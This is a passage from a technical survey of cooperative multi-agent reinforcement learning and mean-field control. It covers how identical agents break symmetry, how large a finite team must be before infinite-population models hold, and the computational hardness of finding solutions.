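Convexity is also rare when agents influence one another's states and have only private information, because they may have an incentive to signal to each other through their actions (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024, *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time*). Without convexity, identical policies are guaranteed to be optimal only when the population is infinite.

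*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) relates the need for different behaviour to how the reward combines agents' efforts. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two goals, and the team's reward is the lower of the two goals' scores. If a goal's score is the larger of the two efforts spent on it, agents that specialise in different goals earn 1, while agents that split their effort evenly earn 0.5. If the score is the smaller effort, specialists earn 0 and agents that split evenly still earn 0.5. In general, the team gains from different behaviour when the rule that combines agents' efforts on one goal is convex and the rule that combines the goals' scores is concave. Experiments with goal capture and a game of tag supported this prediction.

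### Why training can get stuck

A team that has learned a shared policy can't always improve by letting one member specialise. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider two taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 1 for each group it serves. If each taxi chooses a group by tossing a coin, the team earns 1.5 on average. Changing one taxi's policy doesn't help, because the other still chooses the same group half the time.

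Emmons and colleagues prove in general that if no small change to a shared policy raises the team's reward, no agent can raise it by changing alone. To see why, suppose one agent could raise the reward by switching to another action. If all agents shifted a tiny probability to that action, the chance of exactly one agent switching would be far larger than the chance of two or more doing so. This small change would raise the team's reward, so the shared policy couldn't have been a local optimum. Improving on a locally optimal shared policy therefore requires at least two agents to change.

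With two taxis, a small joint change is enough. If one taxi goes home with probability 0.6, the other should always go to work, and the team earns 1.6. In randomly generated games with two to five players, the best shared policy found was randomized in 36% to 60% of cases. Emmons and colleagues show that these randomized policies are not local optima once agents can follow different policies.

Sometimes the shared policy is still the better choice. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action $a$, and slightly more if exactly one chooses $b$ and the others choose $c$. If each robot chooses $b$ with probability 0.1 and $c$ otherwise, they achieve the second arrangement only 39% of the time, so it would have to earn about 2.6 to be worth trying.

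Separate policies don't guarantee coordination either. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a game in which two agents earn 0 if both choose action 0, 2 if exactly one chooses action 1, and −1 if both do. If both start with action 0, each learns that switching alone would earn 2, so both switch and earn −1. Updating the agents one after another avoids this, but the number of updates in each round then grows with the size of the team.

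### Agreeing on one of several plans

Disagreement about plans causes a loss that doesn't fade in large populations. In Bayraktar and Kara's earlier example, an even split and everyone in place 0 were equally good, but a team divided between the two plans achieved neither. If a share $q$ of the agents follows the even-split plan and the rest follow the other, $q/2$ of the population ends up in place 1, and the cost at each step is

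$$\tfrac12\min(q,\,1-q).$$

Even if only a tenth of the agents follow a different plan from the rest, the cost is 0.05 per step.

If each agent chooses a plan by tossing a coin, the expected cost per step rises with team size, from 0.03 for two agents to 0.12 for four, 0.22 for 100 and 0.25 in the limit. A small team often reaches a good distribution by chance, while a large one reliably ends up between the two good ones. This is consistent with Sanjari and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that a good common policy exists but not that agents will choose the same one.

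Separately trained agents face the same difficulty, which Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) call "mutually incompatible symmetry breaking" in *Expected Return Symmetries*. In their example, two agents earn 1 if both go left or both go right, and −1 otherwise. One training run may settle on left and another on right, so agents from these two runs earn −1 when paired. In a similar game from *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), agents trained together earn 2 by settling on one of two actions, but agents from different runs average less than 1. They could earn 1, half the best reward, by always choosing a third action that doesn't rely on a prior agreement.

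An agreement at the start solves the problem only if the agents don't have to choose again later. If they do, they can all base the choice on a shared random signal, without exchanging observations. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses such a signal for agents that learn from recorded data containing several ways of coordinating. The agents use the signal to select the same way of coordinating, then each acts on its own observations. Without the signal, independent agents can't reproduce recordings in which two agents always act differently but sometimes swap roles.

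However, a shared signal doesn't separate identical agents, because two agents in the same place that apply the same policy to the same signal still have the same probability of going to each place. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent has its own policy, so the signal can send them to different places.

### Labels, roles and random ranks

The simplest way to tell identical agents apart is to number them. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent a different optimal policy for each agent if its input includes the agent's identity. But a planner that tracks identities loses the main computational advantage of mean-field control. One hundred agents in two places have 101 possible counts, but about $10^{30}$ arrangements if the agents are labeled.

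Labels can also be hard to learn from. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared three ways of training agents in one game that rewards different actions and another that rewards identical ones. These are the average rewards over ten runs:

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
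| Different actions | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Labels helped only a little in the first game and hurt performance in the second. Separate networks did best in the first game, but their score of 0.64 with 16 agents may not mean that the agents learned to coordinate. The shared network's scores suggest that the reward is the number of different actions chosen, divided by the number of agents. If so, 16 agents choosing at random among 16 actions would also average 0.64.

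Tessera and colleagues attribute the labels' poor results to conflicting updates, in which agents with similar observations but different tasks push the same network weights in opposite directions. A network that received the label without the observation did better in the first game at every team size. They propose a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of each agent's policy from its label. In a task where four agents had to spread out, it matched separate networks, while ordinary shared networks struggled. The method also worked with up to 30 agents in other tasks. Its main drawback is the number of parameters. The simplest version stores a full set of policy weights for every agent, so 1,000 agents with 10,000 weights each need ten million.

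Roles need far fewer distinctions than individual labels. If 50 agents have the role "go to place 0" and 50 have the role "go to place 1", the team splits exactly in half, and the planner has only $51^2=2{,}601$ combinations of counts to consider. The roles work like the classes in a mixed fleet, even though the agents are physically identical. But someone has to assign the roles and keep them balanced. If ten agents with the first role break down, 44% of the remaining team is in place 0, an error of 0.056. That is larger than the average error of 0.042 if the 90 remaining agents chose places by tossing coins.

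Patil and colleagues avoid permanent labels by having agents rank themselves at every step. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and an attention network lets it take into account only the agents with higher numbers. The highest-ranked agent therefore acts without regard to its teammates, and the others can adapt to those above them. All the agents still use the same network, and they need only one round of messages, whereas methods in which agents choose one after another need more rounds as the team grows.

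In a game where two agents must choose different actions, this method always succeeded, while the alternatives without random ranks succeeded about 50% of the time. It also succeeded with three agents and three actions, but not when trained with two agents and then run with three. In continuous movement tasks, a policy trained with four agents worked for teams of two to eight. Unstructured noise is not enough, since the team won none of its simulated battles when Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with random dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random.

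Permanent labels are more reliable than noise when they are available. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested drones that had to spread out to find a target. Under one communication method, the average distance between drones was 12.1 with labels, 11.3 without them and 8.7 with random noise. The difference between the first two is within the margins of error. The unlabelled drones could also separate, because they chose actions at random and remembered what they had done. When they always took the action with the highest probability, they all made the same choice.

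Random ranks also take more communication as the team grows, because every agent must receive everyone else's number. For an even split, agents with numbers below the median could go to place 0 and the rest to place 1. If they compare their numbers with 0.5 instead, they need no messages, and each agent is in effect tossing a coin. The messages remove an average error of 0.04 for 100 agents, but only 0.004 for 10,000.

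## Thresholds, long horizons and the population size needed

When agents choose independently, the distribution of a team of $N$ agents differs from the predicted one by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. This error has little effect if rewards, transitions and policies change gradually with the distribution and small deviations don't grow over time. If one of these conditions fails, a team may need millions of agents before the infinite-population model describes it well, and in some cases no number of agents is enough.

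### Rewards that jump

In an example by Guan and colleagues, a team earns a reward only if the share of its agents in one state equals a given irrational number, such as $1/\sqrt2$ (about 70.7%). An infinite team earns 1 if each agent goes to that state with probability $1/\sqrt2$. In a finite team of $N$ agents, the share is a whole number divided by $N$, which can never equal $1/\sqrt2$, so the team earns 0 even if a planner tells each agent where to go.

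A steep but continuous reward causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the reward is 1 at the target share and falls by $b$ per unit of distance from it, down to 0. If the agents randomise independently, the average loss is about $0.36\,b/\sqrt N$. With $b=100$, keeping the loss to 0.1 takes about 130,000 agents. A planner who assigns the agents individually can bring the share within $1/(2N)$ of the target, so 500 agents are enough to keep the loss to 0.1.

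Thresholds are more common in practice than exact targets. Suppose a load rises only if at least 60% of a team's robots lift it. The team earns 1 if the load rises, and pays half the share of robots that lift. In the infinite model, each robot lifts with probability 0.6 and the team earns 0.7. Finite teams do much worse with that policy, but a slightly higher probability recovers most of the loss:

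| Robots | Failures at 0.6 | Average reward at 0.6 | Better probability | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.615 | 0.69 |

The infinite model correctly predicts the value that a large team can reach, but its policy leaves no margin for random variation and fails about half the time. The necessary margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, although no margin helps with the irrational target.

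A load that needs five lifters regardless of team size is a different case. If each robot volunteers with probability $5/N$, fewer than five volunteer 44% of the time in a large team. Reducing this to 1% requires an average of 11.6 volunteers, and these figures barely change as $N$ grows. In a team of 10,000, the reward jumps as the share of robots lifting rises from 0.04% to 0.05%. This gap narrows as $N$ grows, so no fixed Lipschitz constant covers all team sizes. Assigning roles to specific robots, instead of having each volunteer at random, solves this.

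An optimal policy can also change abruptly with the distribution of agents. When Gu and colleagues compare the best values of the finite and infinite teams, they assume that each team has an optimal policy that changes gradually with the distribution. Suppose robots in two aisles earn a reward for gathering in one of them and receive a small penalty for crossing to the other. The optimal policy sends every robot to the fuller aisle, so it switches abruptly at an even split. The switch is harmless in this example because both aisles are equally good at that point, but the theorem does not cover this case.

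### Errors that grow over time

Suppose the population dynamics multiply any deviation by $L$ at each step, while chance adds a new error of about $1/\sqrt N$. After $T$ steps, the total error is about

$$\frac{1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a million agents and ten steps, this is 0.002 if $L=1/2$, 0.01 if $L=1$ and 1.02 if $L=2$. With $L=1/2$, earlier errors shrink at each step, so the total stays below 0.002 for any horizon. With $L=2$, the error is as large as the whole population, so the prediction is useless.

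In a team of robots that follow the crowd, each robot might go left at the next step with probability $2x-\tfrac12$, kept between 0 and 1, where $x$ is the share of the team now on the left. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split. If a million robots each choose their first side by coin toss, they typically miss an even split by about 0.05 percentage points, and this gap doubles on average at each step. After about 11 steps they are usually all on the same side, where they remain. Making the team four times as large halves the initial gap, which delays this outcome by only one step, so a trillion robots reach it after about 21 steps.

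A planner who can influence the split may prevent the collapse. Suppose the planner observes $x$ and can raise or lower each robot's probability of going left by up to 0.01. This fully offsets the doubled gap when the gap is below 0.005, and stops gaps below 0.01 from growing. In a team of a million, chance adds a gap of about 0.0005 per step, so the planner can hold the split for a very long time. In a team of 1,000, chance alone adds a gap of more than 0.01 on about half of all steps. The population size needed therefore depends mainly on how strongly the planner can intervene, and hardly at all on the horizon.

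### The condition on discounting

For discounted rewards, the condition $\gamma L<1$ in Gu and colleagues' error bound limits this growth. Written out, it is

$$\gamma(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)<1.$$

If the state distribution changes by $u$ (in total absolute difference) and the action distribution by $v$, an agent's next-state probabilities change by at most $L_P(u+v)$ and the policy's action probabilities by at most $L_\Pi u$.

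In $2L_P+1$, the 1 accounts for agents already in the wrong states, one $L_P$ for their effect on how others move, and the other $L_P$ for the resulting wrong mix of actions. The factor $1+L_\Pi$ appears because the policy also responds to the wrong distribution.

If $L_P$ and $L_\Pi$ are both 1, the condition becomes $\gamma<1/6$, so a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 3% of the same reward now. At $\gamma=0.9$, $L_P$ must be below 0.056 even if the policy ignores the distribution. Any response to the distribution also makes the condition harder to meet, even if the response is helpful. A planner who steers the robots back to an even split raises $L_\Pi$ and so worsens the bound, although this makes the prediction more accurate.

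Breaking the condition slows convergence but does not prevent it. Errors in the distribution cannot grow beyond a fixed size, and discounting shrinks the effect of late ones. If $\gamma L>1$, the errors can reach their maximum after about $\log_L\sqrt N$ steps, and rewards from then on have a weight of order $\gamma^{\log_L\sqrt N}$. The total error is then at most of order

$$N^{-\ln(1/\gamma)/(2\ln L)}.$$

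For $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=2$, the rate is $N^{-0.076}$, so halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many agents, compared with four times as many at the usual $N^{-1/2}$ rate.

The guarantee can require a large team even when the condition holds. Suppose there are two states and two actions, $\gamma=0.5$, $L_P=0.25$, the policy ignores the distribution, and rewards are at most 1 in size with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constants in Gu and colleagues' proof then give an error of at most $97/\sqrt N$, while the total reward cannot exceed 2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 930,000 agents.

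The paper's experiment is outside the theorem's range. Between 5 and 100 senders share a link, which drops each sender's packets with probability $(F-0.4)/F$ when the average sending rate $F$ exceeds 0.4. Just above 0.4, this probability rises by 2.5 per unit of $F$, which makes $L_P$ at least 1.25. Even if policies ignored the distribution, the theorem's condition would require $\gamma$ below 0.29, and the experiment uses $\gamma=0.5$.

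With fewer than 35 senders, the deep-learning method Deep PPQ did best, but its performance fell as the team grew. The mean-field method's lead in larger teams therefore reflects this decline as well as the accuracy of the mean-field model. Gu and colleagues did not measure how far either method was from the best possible policy for $N$ agents.

A finite horizon removes the need for discounting, but the constants grow with its length. In Guan and colleagues' analysis of two teams, the Lipschitz constant of the value at least doubles with each additional step. For ten steps it is at least 2,047 times that of the reward, even if no agent affects another's movements. Much of this growth is an artefact of the proof, because when agents move independently, the distributions a team can reach depend only on its own distribution, and a factor of 11 is enough.

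With no discounting and no final step, the planner minimises the long-run average cost, and late errors count fully. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control*, prove that the best average cost for $N$ agents converges to that of the infinite population. They also show that a policy computed for the infinite population with a discount factor close enough to 1 is nearly optimal for a large team. One set of their conditions limits the Lipschitz constant of the agents' movements. Some limit is necessary because, in the example of the crowd-following robots, every finite team ends up on one side while the infinite model predicts an even split forever.

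### A game that needs exponentially many agents

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study how much of this growth is unavoidable in mean-field games. They measure error by exploitability, the most that one agent can gain by changing its policy while all the others follow the infinite-population equilibrium. Let $L$ now be the Lipschitz constant of the map from one population distribution to the next. Over $H$ steps, exploitability is at most of order

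$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L}\quad(L\ne1),\qquad \frac{H^3}{\sqrt N}\quad(L=1).$$

For discounted games in which the population has settled into a steady state, the bound is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$ if the dynamics never increase the difference between two distributions. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ is one million.

They also prove that exponential growth can be real. In one game with Lipschitz rewards and movements, exploitability is of order $H$ unless the number of agents is at least of order $2^H$. That is about a million for $H=20$ and a trillion for $H=40$, leaving out the constant. The game has six states and two actions, and each round takes two steps:

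1. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. It chooses A or B and moves to one of four states that record its side and its choice.
2. The agent receives a reward. A pays the share of agents on the agent's own side, divided by the larger of the two shares. B pays the share on the other side, divided by the same number.
3. The agent returns to the left with probability $\tfrac12+8(x-\tfrac12)$, kept between 0 and 1, where $x$ is the share that was on the left. Otherwise it goes right.

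In an infinite population $x$ stays at one half, so A and B both pay 1. A small bonus for the less popular action makes an equal mix of A and B the only equilibrium. In a population of a million, the gap grows about eightfold per round, and after about four rounds everyone is on the same side. From then on A pays 1 and B pays nothing, so agents that mix equally earn one half on average, while an agent that always chooses A earns 1. Over 20 steps, such an agent gains about 3 out of a possible 10. (The printed version of the better policy chooses B on the right, which would earn nothing there. The argument needs A on both sides.)

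A million agents are therefore far too few for $H=20$ in this game. Keeping the population near an even split for that long would take about $8^{20}$, or $10^{18}$, agents. Yardim and colleagues note that a more complicated construction raises the requirement from $2^H$ to almost $L_P^H$. The constants in their proof are weak. For 1,000 agents, the guaranteed gain becomes positive only after about 106 steps, so $2^H$ describes how the requirement grows but can't be used to estimate the population needed for $H=20$.

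In a similar game with discounting, exploitability can be at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$ when $\gamma$ is above $1/\sqrt2$. This lower bound matches the rate in the earlier calculation if gaps double every two steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, halving the bound takes almost 100 times as many agents. At $\gamma=0.99$, a million times as many agents reduce it by less than a fifth.

### What carries over to cooperative teams

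Exploitability has no direct meaning for a team, whose members don't try to gain at one another's expense, but part of the proof doesn't involve incentives. The agents' actions don't affect whether they go left or right, so no planner could keep them evenly split. For any set of policies, the expected distance between the actual distribution and the predicted one is at least of order $\min\{1,2^H/\sqrt N\}$. This bound also holds for mean-field control, and a planner whose reward depends on the split will predict the wrong value.

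A wrong prediction does not always lead to a bad policy. If no policy can affect the split, the planner loses nothing by failing to control it. The policies in the game also depend only on time and an agent's own state, whereas agents in mean-field control can usually respond to the actual distribution. A team that saw all its members on one side could then switch to A.

With a different reward, the error substantially reduces the team's return even with perfect observation. Suppose a planner must first send the whole team to one of two sites, and nobody can leave. The safe site gives each agent a reward of 0.6 per step. At the other site, agents follow the crowd with a doubling gap, as before, and each receives $1-2|x-\tfrac12|$ per step, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all agents are on the same side.

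Over 50 steps, the infinite model predicts a reward of 50 at the crowd-following site and 30 at the safe one, so the planner chooses the crowd-following site, where a million agents would earn only about 10. This choice is correct only with about $4^{30}$, or $10^{18}$, agents. Cooperative control can therefore also need exponentially many agents, at least when the planner can neither correct the gap nor reverse the decision.

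### Computing the solution

The infinite-population problem can be hard to solve, however many agents the real system has. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game can be PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. The result holds even when the game has only two steps and movement between states doesn't depend on the population. If rewards are also linear in the population distribution, the problem is still PPAD-complete when the required accuracy is part of the input. Even for a fixed policy, finding a distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged can be PPAD-complete.

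The equilibrium results don't apply to a planner, because a planner maximises a single objective and does not have to make everyone's best responses consistent. The result for a fixed policy doesn't involve incentives, so it can still apply to a planner, but one with a finite horizon can avoid the problem by computing the distribution one step at a time.

Cooperative control can also be computationally hard. Suppose agents choose among many sites, some of which are linked, and each agent earns the share of the population at sites linked to its own. If the agents spread evenly over $m$ sites that are all linked to one another, each earns $1-1/m$. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the highest average earnings are $1-1/m$ with $m$ the size of the largest such group. Computing the best value therefore means finding the size of the largest fully linked group in a network, which is NP-hard.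 With five sites the planner can check all 31 possible groups, but with 100 sites there are about $10^{30}$.
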